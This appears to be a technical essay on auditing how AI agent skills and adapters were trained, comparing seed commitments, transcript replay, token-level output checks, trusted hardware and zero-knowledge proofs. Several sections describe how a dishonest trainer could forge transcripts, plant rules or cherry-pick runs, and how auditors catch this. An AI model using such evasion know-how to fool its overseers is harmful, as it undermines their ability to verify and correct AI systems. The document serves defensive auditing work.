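1. The firm publishes a digest of all its inputs: the tasks, code, starting text, model weights, settings and hardware set-up. It also states how many runs it will make and how it will choose among them.
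2. At a time named in advance, a source outside the firm's control produces a public random number. This could be a lottery draw or a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule.
3. The firm computes the seed for each run from its published digest, the public number and the number of the run.
4. The firm trains, and publishes the digest of every result. An auditor recomputes the seeds, checks that the commitment came before the draw, and replays the run.

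The firm can no longer search for a convenient seed, because any change to its inputs changes the digest and requires a new commitment and a new draw. A single honest run can still have the flaw by chance, with probability 1%. If the firm declares five runs and picks one, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one has the flaw and the firm could pick it. The procedure also doesn't stop the firm from experimenting beforehand to find settings that make the flaw more common. An auditor would have to examine the settings for that.

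The remedy fails if the firm can hide the runs it doesn't like. It could make 100 commitments, each with a trivial change to a comment in the code, and receive 100 seeds. If it then published only one result, it would have as much choice as before. The firm therefore has to record every commitment in a public log under its own name and publish the outcome of each one. A customer who finds one skill and 99 unexplained entries knows roughly how much choice the firm had. The log would also have to make it hard for the firm to register runs under other names.

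A ban on abandoned runs would be too strict, because honest developers have good reasons to stop. Donaghy and colleagues abandoned an earlier run of Open-1B after its training signal began to drift at about 116 billion tokens. They traced the problem to a fault in their code, fixed it and started again. The log could record that kind of explanation, along with the checkpoints that would let an outsider confirm it.

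Crashes are less of a problem when training replays exactly, because restarting doesn't give the trainer a chance at a different result. In ordinary training, a trainer could use a crash as an excuse to try again. Open-1B's final run had to restart from saved checkpoints several times. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the developers used the digests to check that both versions agreed.

### Skills written by a closed model

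None of these methods can replay the firm's original text skill, because hosted models wrote it and their provider controls the random draws, the arithmetic and the weights. A referee could narrow a dispute to one response from the model but could not recompute any of the arithmetic behind it. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for services that fine-tune closed models, where only auditors whom the trainer trusts with the weights can repeat the work.

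The provider could offer replay itself, but it would have to keep every old version of the model, accept a seed for each request, run an engine whose output does not depend on other customers' traffic, and repeat old requests when an auditor asked. Even then, the auditor would have to trust the provider that the same weights had produced both answers. Without such a service, an auditor has only the responses that the firm saved during training.

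## Can an auditor check a recorded run without drawing the samples again?

An auditor can check a large part of the training from the saved responses. Models wrote the proposed edits and the spreadsheet code, and ordinary software did the rest: it built the prompts, ran the code, scored the workbooks, applied the edits and selected which ones to keep. The auditor can feed the recorded model outputs into the same software instead of querying the models again. This replay has no random steps, so it should reproduce the firm's skill file byte for byte.

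### Replaying the spreadsheet run

The auditor needs the transcript, the training code, the starting skill and the three task sets. For each of the eight training steps, the auditor takes some parts from the transcript and recomputes the rest.

| Part of a step | What produced it | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of 40 training tasks | Training program, using the seed | Recomputes it |
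| Prompts to both models | Training program | Rebuilds them and compares them with the recorded ones |
| Spreadsheet code | Target model | Takes it from the transcript |
| Results of running the code | Spreadsheet library | Runs the code again and compares |
| Scores | Grader | Recomputes them |
| Proposed, merged and ranked edits | Optimizer model | Takes them from the transcript |
| Edited skill | Training program | Applies the edits again |
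| Decision to accept or reject | Gate | Recomputes it from the selection scores |

Rebuilding the prompts lets the auditor check the entries against one another. The prompts in step 5 contain the skill as it stood after step 4, so if someone altered an edit in step 4, the rebuilt prompts in step 5 would differ from the recorded ones. The transcript also has to include the notes that SkillOpt's optimizer model writes on which kinds of edit helped and which failed. According to Yang and colleagues, the program adds these notes to later prompts but leaves them out of the finished skill. Without them, the auditor could not rebuild those prompts.

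Suppose the current skill solves 27 of the 40 selection tasks, and the optimizer model proposes replacing "Write the results to the target cells" with "Compute the results in Python and write them as fixed values". The auditor finds the old sentence in the skill, replaces it, reruns the recorded code for the selection tasks and counts 28 correct workbooks. The gate accepts the edit, as it did in the firm's run. If the auditor had counted only 27, the gate would have rejected the edit because of the tie, and the next prompts would have contained the old sentence.

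SkillOpt already saves a report at each step that lists which edits the program applied and which it skipped. In another mode, the optimizer model rewrites the whole skill instead of editing it. A replay is less informative in that mode because the auditor only copies the new text from the transcript.

The replay takes little compute because it needs no model calls. Yang and colleagues let the target model take up to 30 turns on a spreadsheet task, so the firm's 640 rollouts contain at most 19,200 pieces of code to run again. At one second each, running all 19,200 would take a little over five hours on one processor core.

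### Tool results and two meanings of "replay"

An auditor can either run the tools again or accept their recorded results as inputs. A strict standard for coding agents requires running the tools again. Under this standard, the log of an agent's session, called its trajectory, is execution-reproducible if it passes two tests. Replaying the agent's file edits on the code as it was just before the session must produce exactly the files that entered the project afterwards. Rerunning the agent's shell commands in the same folder must produce the same output, byte for byte.

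Even an accurate log that passes the test on edits can fail the test on commands, because a command may not give the same output twice. A script that prints how long it took will print a different number next time. Other outputs depend on an installed package, a network connection or a seed that the log does not contain. The auditor can at least learn from this kind of failure which part of the environment the firm forgot to record. If a skill searches the news, the auditor has to take each recorded page on trust.

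*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls just before they run. A replay of an experiment feeds in the stored model outputs and tool events, recomputes the system's own decisions, and succeeds only if every deterministic field matches. A separate mode calls the models again, and the paper labels its results a "non-deterministic replication". Skill certificates could adopt this distinction, because without such labels a customer could easily take "replayed" to mean that someone had repeated the training.

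They also record which model judged each attack and a digest of its prompt. A skill firm should do the same if a model grades its tasks. The scores would then be model outputs, so the auditor could not recompute them the way it could with a grader that reads cells.

*EVISKILL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "replay" for a mixture of repeating recorded steps and running the agent live. Its training method saves each proposed correction on a card, together with the stretches of earlier rollouts that prompted it. To test an edit, the program restores the state of the task by repeating the recorded steps up to the start of one of these stretches. The agent then continues live with the edited skill. Another model compares the old and new stretches and accepts the edit, rejects it or sends it back for revision.

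Many plausible edits failed this test. In 18 training runs, 20.7% of the edits failed at the first attempt on ALFWorld, the simulated household, as did about 42% on two other benchmarks. Leaving the test out lowered average success by 2.5 to 4.6 percentage points with three GPT models. These results are about behavior, and a second live continuation might turn out differently. The cards are more useful than the test for tracing where a rule came from. An auditor who wonders why a skill tells agents to write fixed values can look up the rollouts that led to that rule.

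### What a match proves

A successful replay shows only that the skill file follows from this transcript, these tasks, this starting text and this code. This rules out an employee adding a rule after training, the gate accepting a tie, and anyone making up the scores.

But the replay does not show that the transcript is genuine. The firm could forge one without inventing 640 rollouts. An employee could write a rule by hand, present it as a response from the optimizer model, and then run the target model honestly on the selection tasks. If the score rose, the gate would accept the rule, everything after that would be real, and the replay would match the transcript exactly.

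SkillOpt makes this forgery easier because few updates pass the gate. A single invented response could supply most of the finished skill, as one accepted update did for the questions about office documents. Hardware that signs each output as the model produces it could prevent such forgery. An auditor with the model's weights can also test the recorded text directly.

### Testing whether the declared model wrote the text

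A model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. The auditor already has the whole text, so the model can compute the probability of each recorded token in a single pass. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a pass often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does. The check also avoids the problem that makes repeated training runs drift apart. After a mismatch, it continues from the recorded token, so one rounding error has little effect on the rest of the check.

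The simplest test averages how surprising the recorded tokens are to the declared model. If the model gives the recorded word "values" a probability of 0.5, the word's surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Text from the declared model should have about the average surprise that is usual for that model, while text from another source will often have a higher average.

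This test needs no seed, but it is easy to fool. Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save money, and adjusted the temperature until the average surprise matched the original model's. The test then did little better than chance. A firm could also ask the real optimizer model for 50 responses and keep the one with the rule it wanted. That response would be genuine, and its average surprise would look normal.

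### The stronger check with a shared seed

If the firm recorded the seed, the auditor can ask the much narrower question of whether the model would have picked the recorded token with that seed. Most modern inference engines pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total. The seed determines the random numbers, so the firm and the auditor add the same ones.

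A small example at temperature 1 uses the three candidates from the drafting of a rule, with the logarithms of their probabilities as scores.

| Candidate | Probability | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| values | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.100 | −0.593 |
| computed | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.620 | −0.584 |
| static | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.300 | −1.909 |

The firm's model picks "computed" by a narrow margin. On the auditor's GPU, rounding might raise the total for "values" to −0.580, and the auditor would then pick that word. The recorded token, "computed", would trail by only 0.004, a gap typical of rounding. If an employee had typed "static" instead, it would trail by about 1.3. The unseeded test would distinguish these cases much less reliably, since a word with a probability of 0.2 is not surprising.

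Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens exactly matched the auditor's. Where the tokens differed, usually only two or three were possible. They tested three open-weight models under nine configurations each, some honest and some not, with about a million tokens per configuration. They set the threshold by measuring the gaps in honest runs on different types of GPU.

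The check then separated honest output from that of a 4-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It detected a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens. This result is the most relevant to a forged response, because text that the right model wrote with different random numbers is closer to the genuine output than text an employee wrote. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In one model, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the comparison included honest runs from several GPU types, but it could when the auditor used the same hardware as the provider.

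A single planted rule is harder to find than a wrong model. In 5,000 tokens, an honest run may have about 100 mismatches, and a planted sentence of 20 tokens adds at most 20 more, which hardly changes the average. But 20 mismatches in a row would be very unusual in an honest run, so the auditor should check where the mismatches fall as well as their number. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that scores which give more weight to rare, large gaps work better for rare faults.

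Checking only the few optimizer responses that contributed text to the finished skill would not be enough, because the firm could invent failed rollouts that lead the optimizer model to propose the desired rule in a genuine response. The auditor would also have to check those rollouts and the selection attempts used to accept the edit. With four accepted updates out of eight steps, that already means checking half of the 640 rollouts, so it makes sense to check them all. At three dollars per million tokens, checking a run of 21.4 million tokens would cost about $64.

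The method requires the firm to record a seed for each request and the exact procedure for drawing tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a convenient procedure in which the random choice for each token depends on a digest of the seed and the token's position. An auditor can then check token 500 without repeating the first 499 draws. The firm must also commit to its seeds before anyone can know them, as in the procedure for full replay.

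If the firm and the auditor have the same type of GPU, they may not need a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that records the seed and the sampling procedure in a receipt. The digests of the prompt, the model's raw scores and the tokens matched in all 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs. The raw scores differed by about one part in ten million between an H100 and an older A100, so the service would need a separate group of auditors for each GPU type.

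### Fingerprints from untrusted workers

Other checks use activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to its probabilities. Activations carry information even when the tokens match, so an auditor needs far less text. Once every 32 tokens, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) selects the 128 largest numbers from the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs small numbers more. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points, so the provider can store its 128 coefficients at 2 bytes each instead of the points themselves. With 2 more bytes for decoding, the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 for the full activations for 32 tokens.

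The auditor passes the text through the model, finds the same 128 numbers and compares them with those in the fingerprint. The fingerprint fails if more than 38 of them differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Ong and colleagues tested three models with different GPUs and software, and detected every changed model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the fixed thresholds miss small changes such as rounded weights. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit weights using 2 tokens.

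Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, used TOPLOC in a real training run. They trained a model of 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with rollouts from volunteers' machines around the world. Workers earned rewards for valid rollouts, so they had reasons to cheat, for instance by running a smaller model. Trusted machines checked the work in several ways:

- They recomputed the fingerprints, up to 100 times faster than the workers had generated the text. Producing the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%.
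- They checked that a response ended at the maximum length or with an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1. This kept workers from cutting responses short.
- They looked at the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If a smaller model had written the text, many tokens would have a probability near zero under the large one.
- They computed which tasks each worker should have received from its address, the training step and its number of submissions, so workers could not pick easy tasks.

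The firm could use most of these checks for its adapter, but in INTELLECT-2 they protected an honest trainer from dishonest workers. The firm's customer has to consider that the trainer may be dishonest, so an outside auditor would have to repeat the checks with the exact version of the adapter that produced each rollout. In INTELLECT-2, the servers that distributed the weights kept only the last five versions, which is enough for training but not for a later audit.

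Fingerprints also fail to detect the forgery that matters most for the text skill. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider can write any text, pass it through the correct model and save perfect fingerprints, because fingerprints don't show whether the model wrote the text or only processed it. This forgery doesn't help a worker who wants to save computing power, since it still requires running the large model, but it does work for an employee who wants to plant a rule.

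### When the model is closed

All of these checks need the model's weights. They work for an open-weight model even if another company hosts it, as long as the host accepts seeds and discloses how it draws tokens. Checking a host is worthwhile even if nobody suspects cheating. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to those of a reference version.

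Without a shared seed, an auditor can also spot-check a host by asking for answers at temperature 0, which involve no random draws. But a dishonest host could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for all other requests.

Only the provider of a closed model can vouch for the model's output. The provider could keep a digest of each request and response and later confirm that its service returned the recorded text for the recorded prompt. If the confirmation also included the number of times the firm had sent that prompt, an auditor could tell if the firm had sent it 50 times and kept one response. The auditor would still have to trust the provider about which weights produced the text. Without the provider's help, the auditor can send the recorded prompt again and see whether similar rules come back, but this shows at most that the recorded response is plausible.

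The firm can avoid this dependence by using open-weight models as both target and optimizer, but it may get a weaker skill. If only the target model is open, the auditor can check all the rollouts but not the optimizer responses that supplied the skill's text. Yang and colleagues tested using a small target model as its own optimizer. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-5.4-nano scored 23.5% without a skill, 42.5% with a skill written by GPT-5.5, and 35.4% with one it had written itself. In four such comparisons, the weaker optimizer achieved 56 to 74% of the stronger one's gain. The test used only closed models. The best open-weight models are much stronger than GPT-5.4-nano, so the firm might lose less.

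### Adapters and the trouble with tolerances

An auditor can treat rollouts as inputs for the adapter too. The recorded rollouts then serve as the fixed text files do in pretraining, and the auditor recomputes only the weight updates. This saves most of the work, since generating rollouts took most of the compute in INTELLECT-2. With the same hardware and deterministic routines, the adapter's digest should match after every update. As with the text skill, a match shows that the adapter follows from the rollouts, but the auditor needs the seed check to find out whether the policy produced them.

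Without exact routines, an auditor has to accept weights that are close but not identical. Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes this approach. The trainer saves checkpoints and records the data used between them. A verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and accepts the result if the resulting weights are within a threshold distance of the saved ones.

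Later researchers forged such proofs. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the allowance for hardware differences makes this possible, because a forger can produce checkpoints that fall within the allowance but were never part of an honest run. Comparing distances also requires the weights themselves, whereas an exact comparison needs only digests. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that checking every step by distance would take more than 140 times the storage of their exact method and would still leave some errors. A later version of proof-of-learning resists several known forgeries, but it covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from given answers, and it assumes that a model briefly fits recent training data too closely.

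Zhu and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, even when nobody has cheated, the probabilities from two engines can differ by almost as much as one training update changes them. An auditor who tolerated that much difference could miss an update that the firm had skipped or replaced.

The seed check for text has a smaller version of the same problem. In a response of 1,000 tokens, an honest run may have about 20 mismatches, nearly all at points where two candidate tokens were almost tied. A dishonest firm could choose either token at 20 such points and let the model continue normally after each choice. About a million (2²⁰) different responses would then pass. Most would contain ordinary advice, but the firm could search among them for one with the rule it wanted. An auditor can prevent this by rerunning the accepted responses on the firm's type of GPU, with deterministic routines,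 and requiring every token to match.

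## Can trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof replace the replay?

An auditor who checks a finished run depends on records the firm made itself. Hardware can instead produce evidence during training. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change through software, because the processor encrypts and guards its memory. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it loaded there. If the firm trains its spreadsheet skill in a TEE, the customer gets signed evidence about that one run without anyone having to repeat it.

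### How Kettle signs a build

Current TEEs from AMD and Intel protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on a physical one, the host. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a system from the company Confidential.ai that builds software inside such a machine. The developer first fixes the version and digest of every dependency. The build then goes as follows:

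1. The developer sends the host a reference to one revision of the source and a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The host starts a fresh virtual machine from Kettle's public system image. As each component loads, from the firmware to Kettle itself, the processor computes its digest and folds it into a running value: new measurement = digest(old measurement, component's digest). The final value is the launch measurement, which depends on every byte loaded and on the order of loading.
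3. Kettle fetches the source and dependencies and compares them with the expected digests. If one differs, the build stops.
4. Kettle runs the project's usual build commands and computes the digest of each finished file.
5. It writes a provenance record in SLSA's format, with the digests of the source, dependencies, tools and finished files.
6. It passes 64 bytes to the processor. The record's digest fills 32 of them and the nonce goes into the rest. The processor signs these bytes together with the launch measurement.

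To verify a file, the customer checks that the signature traces back to AMD or Intel and that the launch measurement belongs to a known release of Kettle. The customer also checks that the record's digest matches the signed one and that the file's digest matches the one in the record. An ordinary build service signs with its own key, which an intruder or a dishonest employee might misuse. Kettle has no signing key of its own, because the only key used is inside the processor.

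A launch measurement is only a digest, so it cannot show whether the software writes true records. A doctored copy of Kettle that wrote false records would also get a valid signature, but with a different measurement. The customer therefore needs to know the genuine program's measurement. Arko and Asad make Kettle's system image a reproducible build, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and compute the value the processor should report. The method still relies on reproducible builds, but only for this one fixed program, and the work that runs under it can turn out differently every time.

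### A sandbox inside the protected area

Kettle builds on the design in *Attestable Builds*, in which Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) ran builds in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's equivalent of a TEE, which requires customers to trust Amazon's hardware instead of AMD's or Intel's. They point out that the launch measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start. The build then runs the project's own commands, and a malicious command could tamper with the program that keeps the record. Their system therefore confines the build to a sandbox, a restricted area within the TEE. An observer program outside the sandbox receives the digest of the source before the build begins and refuses any later replacement. Kettle has no inner sandbox yet, though Arko and Asad plan one.

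Skill training needs that sandbox more than most builds do, because the target model writes new code for each spreadsheet task and the training job runs it before anyone can review it. A script that could reach the log might change a score.

Hugenroth and colleagues built eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, in 82 minutes on an ordinary machine and 94 minutes in a TEE, only 14% longer. A hardened sandbox raised the total to 134 minutes. Starting the TEE added about 42 seconds per build, which is negligible for a training run that lasts hours. Five of the projects were Debian packages that still did not rebuild identically, and the system certified them as they were.

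The design also suits programs whose developers add randomness on purpose as a security measure, which reproducible builds rule out.

### Where the optimizer model runs

The firm's training run can vary in its random draws, rounding and the order in which proposals arrive without weakening this kind of evidence. The signature would show that a known program recorded the inputs, the transcript and the finished skill in a single run. The firm could still make 20 such runs and publish one, and a poisoned training task would appear among the recorded inputs like any other task.

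For the text skill, a lot depends on the optimizer model. If the firm runs an open-weight model inside the protected area, the record can include the digest of its weights. The training code sends each prompt, receives each response and logs both, and the record identifies that code exactly. An employee then can't forge a response unless the code allows it. If the code requests 50 responses and keeps the one with a convenient rule, someone has to read the code to find that out.

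Less is certain if the job calls a hosted model over the internet. The encrypted connection can end inside the protected area, so the host cannot replace a response on its way in. The record can show that the response came from the provider's server, but not which weights produced it. The firm also has to leave the network open during training, which makes it easier to bring in a skill from elsewhere. The sandbox that Hugenroth and colleagues built can log all traffic in and out, so an auditor could look for connections to unexpected servers.

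The provider could close the gap by running the model in its own TEE. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) outlines a setup in which a server program with public source code loads secret weights, computes their digest and includes it in the signed evidence. The firm's job could check that evidence before sending a prompt. The customer would then know whether the same weights had produced every response, without seeing them.

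The firm can keep its own tasks secret as well. In Kettle's confidential mode, the developer first receives a signed report on the virtual machine, and only then sends the source over an encrypted connection that the host cannot read. Kettle also combines the digests of all inputs in a tree, in which each digest covers the two below it. This lets a developer prove that one input went into a build without listing the others.

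### Training an adapter on protected GPUs

The protected area has to include GPUs to cover the adapter. NVIDIA introduced GPU protection with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered protected H100s at the time, but that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

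The slowdown from trusted hardware depends heavily on the hardware and software used. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a protected H100 generated 17.7% fewer tokens per second with one model and 21.1% fewer with another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a machine with eight B200s. Text generation was 1 to 3% slower with well-chosen settings, but 30 to 40% slower with some standard software. Training steps took 11 to 13% longer with the better configurations and 24% longer with one that used 8-bit numbers. All of the training slowdown came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange.

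Asad and Grunseid also work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low slowdowns, and they did not measure reinforcement learning. The firm's training would alternate between generating rollouts and updating the adapter, so its slowdown would probably fall between their figures for the two. Copying data to a protected GPU is about 15 times slower than usual, but a 44-megabyte adapter would still take only about 13 milliseconds to copy. Training across several machines would be harder, because protected mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card. Even so, a slowdown in that range is small compared with the fivefold one that Open-1B's developers accepted to make their training repeatable.

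A firm with older GPUs has a weaker option. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training on an ordinary GPU while a TEE recomputes selected steps. Like any spot check, this can miss a single dishonest step. The paper's experiments used the small language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

### When the hardware fails

The customer has to trust the chip maker's design and how it guards its keys. Researchers have broken TEEs, and in some cases could interfere with the protected program. Hugenroth and colleagues write that chip makers generally fix such flaws promptly with new firmware. The signed report includes the firmware version, so a customer can reject records produced on vulnerable firmware.

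Physical attacks are harder to handle, and Kettle's design does not cover them. Imamura cites *TEE.Fail* (2026), in which Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted signing keys from current TEEs with equipment that cost less than a thousand dollars. Anyone with such a key can sign a report about a run that never took place. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key of even one GPU. A firm that trains on its own machines has access and a motive, so Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with closely guarded data centers.

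If researchers later find a flaw in a TEE and the chip maker withdraws trust in the old firmware, certificates that depend on that firmware stop being valid. The firm cannot renew a learned skill's certificate by retraining on a repaired machine, because it would get a different skill. It should therefore archive the transcript for an auditor even if it trains in a TEE.

Hugenroth and colleagues also suggest guarding against an untrustworthy chip maker by building the same program on chips from several makers and comparing the results. The customer is then safe as long as at least one maker is trustworthy. This fails for training but would work for replaying a transcript, where an AMD machine and an Intel machine should both produce the same skill file.

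### Signing a test result

A TEE can also provide evidence about behavior. In what Imamura calls an attestable audit, a public test program examines a secret file, which can be source code or a set of weights, inside a TEE. The processor then signs the file's digest together with the test settings and the result. The firm could run its 280 test tasks this way, with the adapter on a protected GPU, and have the score signed. Imamura's prototype performs a much simpler test, scanning a Python script for security problems.

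The firm could run many such audits and show the customer only the favorable ones. Imamura therefore advises customers to specify the tests they require instead of accepting whatever results the developer presents.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip maker. With a zero-knowledge proof of computation, a prover convinces a checker that a certain program produced a certain output, without the checker rerunning the program or learning anything about secret inputs.

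The prover's software records every step of the run and translates the program's rules into equations. If a step adds two numbers, for example, the recorded sum minus both numbers must equal zero. The software encodes the record as polynomials and publishes a commitment to them, which, like a digest, fixes the record without revealing it. The checker then tests the equations at one of 2¹²⁸ points, chosen at random. If the record breaks a rule anywhere, the two sides of some equation are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree one million can be equal at no more than one million points, so an error would escape the test less than once in 10³² attempts.

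In February 2026, Ron and Monperrus applied this to compilers in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*. They ran a small C compiler inside a program that generates a proof of whatever it executes, and compiled 252 C files, some random and some from two widely used cryptographic libraries. The checks rejected every attempt to swap the source, the compiler or the output. For the random files, the median time rose from 0.009 seconds to 79 seconds, and the slowest took more than 16 minutes.

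Checking a proof took about 50 seconds, more than 5,000 times as long as compiling a typical file, so anyone with the source and the compiler would do better to recompile the file. Proofs are more attractive when a second run cannot match the first, as with a learned skill, but then the computation to prove is also much larger. At the ratio Ron and Monperrus measured, proving the roughly five hours of spreadsheet code in the firm's run would take more than five years on one machine.

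### How close proofs of training have come

Training involves far more arithmetic than compiling. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves complete training steps, needed about 15 minutes per step on an image model with 10 million parameters. Srivastava and colleagues put the time at 22 minutes for a batch of 16 images.

Proving that an adapter was trained correctly takes less computation because most of the model's weights stay frozen. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof system for LoRA training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per training step at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, with texts of 2,048 tokens. A laptop can check the proof for the entire run in about 0.2 seconds.

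SkillOpt's spreadsheet run used 21.4 million tokens. If each step covers one such text, proving that many tokens at rank 8 would take about two days. That would be practical, though a larger model would take longer. But such a proof covers only the weight updates, so the rollouts and their scores would still need a separate check.

In Liang and colleagues' method, the trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model scores on them. The trainer cannot tune the model to the test because the weights are already fixed. The proof covers the model's behavior, not its training, so it would hold equally for weights that the trainer had copied from someone else.

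The estimated proving time for a text of 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. These estimates add up the times of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer. Such a proof could in principle also show what probabilities a model gives to recorded text, which is the main thing an auditor needs to find out whether the model wrote it. Proving 21.4 million tokens in pieces of 512 for a model of 13 billion parameters would take one GPU about two months. Many GPUs could share the work, but rollouts are often much longer than 512 tokens, and the strongest open-weight models are many times larger.

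### The routes compared

The table assumes that the firm trains its skill with open-weight models.

| Route | What the customer must trust | What the firm must disclose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | The build platform and the training program's log | The record, to the customer or an auditor | Very little |
| Exact replay | Independent rebuilders and the numerical software | Tasks, code, weights and seeds, to the rebuilders | A second full run, with arithmetic that may be a few percent or several times slower |
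| Check of a recorded run | The auditor, and seeds that the firm could not choose | Transcript, tasks, code, weights and seeds, to the auditor | About $64 for 21.4 million tokens, plus some hours of processor time |
| TEE | The chip maker, the host's physical security and whoever reviewed the code | Training code, to a reviewer; tasks and weights can stay secret | A few percent to about a quarter more time on well-configured B200s |
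| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, the proof software and whoever reviewed the code | Training code, to a reviewer; tasks and weights can stay secret | Perhaps days for the updates to a small adapter, and impractical for a whole run |

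## Can two different skills from the same recipe count as the same?

If a second training run can't return the same file, the customer could ask for equal performance instead of equal bytes. The customer would train a new spreadsheet skill from the firm's recipe (its tasks, code, models and settings) and test it alongside the one the firm sold. If the scores were close enough, the two skills would count as the same. Hatta allows a similar check, with a stated tolerance and a statistical test, where identical bits are infeasible. This comparison also works with hosted models, which rule out an exact replay, as long as the provider still offers them.

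### Retraining and retesting

Suppose the firm's skill solves 224 of the 280 test tasks and the customer's solves 213. The customer's training may have produced a worse skill. But an agent doesn't solve the same tasks every time, so the firm's own skill might also have solved 213 on another day. To tell these explanations apart, someone has to train several skills from one recipe and test each of them several times. If every skill gets m tests, the average scores vary for both reasons:

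variance of average scores = variance from retraining + (variance from retesting) / m

With one test per skill, nobody can say how much of the variation comes from each source.

Hua, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MedSkill-E²*, repeated a whole training procedure. In their method, an agent attempts each training task twice, once free to ignore the skill and once told to read and apply it. Another model then rewrites the skill based on the differences. Each run revises four skills for medical research, such as screening study abstracts for a review. In three runs with the model GLM-5.2, the agent solved 82, 81 and 83 of the same 87 test tasks. In three runs of a simpler rewriting method, it solved 74, 71 and 73. Scores varied little within each recipe, and the two ranges did not overlap.

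Three more training runs, with a model called Atria-Dawn, produced skills that solved 81, 78 and 78 tasks. The original skills, retested unchanged each time, solved 56, 59 and 48. Their scores varied by 11 tasks, compared with only three for the separately trained sets. Agents may have skipped the original skills on some attempts. In a separate experiment with GLM-5.2, better descriptions raised the share of attempts in which the agent opened the skill from 62% to 100%. The Atria-Dawn runs also all used the same records of training attempts, so a customer who started from scratch might get more varied skills.

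In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much scores vary when the same skill is retested without retraining. They used SkillOpt and two other methods to train sixteen skills for three benchmarks and two target models. Each training run started from the same handwritten skill, which tells an agent to check its work before claiming to have finished. They tested every skill three times. The starting skill's best and worst scores on a benchmark were 4.0 to 8.4 points apart, and 12 of the 16 learned skills differed from its average score by less than that gap. Each method ran only once per model and benchmark, so the results don't measure how much a second training run would have differed.

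Two other studies mix both kinds of variation, because each run trained a new skill and tested it once. *ERSkill* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains short search programs that help an agent find facts in long records of past conversations. The study included five runs with each of two models on three benchmarks. Scores from a grading model had standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points, depending on the benchmark and which of the two models was used. With a standard deviation of 3.2 points, more than a quarter of pairs of runs from the same recipe would differ by more than five points.

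The main results in *ERSkill* come from one of five runs. That run's score from the grading model is 0.8 to 3.0 points above the five-run average in all six combinations of model and benchmark. A customer who repeated the training would therefore tend to get a lower score than the published one, even if nothing had gone wrong.

The fourth study, *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, comes from Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). They trained the descriptions a workplace chat agent uses to choose among nine skills, and tested them on 372 requests. Their measure, F1, penalizes both sending a request to the wrong skill and failing to send it to the right one. Over three runs, the standard deviation averaged 0.78 points per skill. But in a separate run with less training data, one description scored 66.7%, compared with 79.7% in the main results. The researchers attribute the difference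 to variation in the live service, and three runs could easily miss an outlier like that.

### Equal scores from unequal skills

The two Atria-Dawn runs that tied at 78 solved different sets of tasks. On questions about laboratory evidence for genetic variants, one solved 22 of 27 and the other 25. The first solved three more of the remaining tasks than the second, so the runs differed on at least six of the 87 tasks. Some of those differences may be retest variation, since each set of skills was tested only once.

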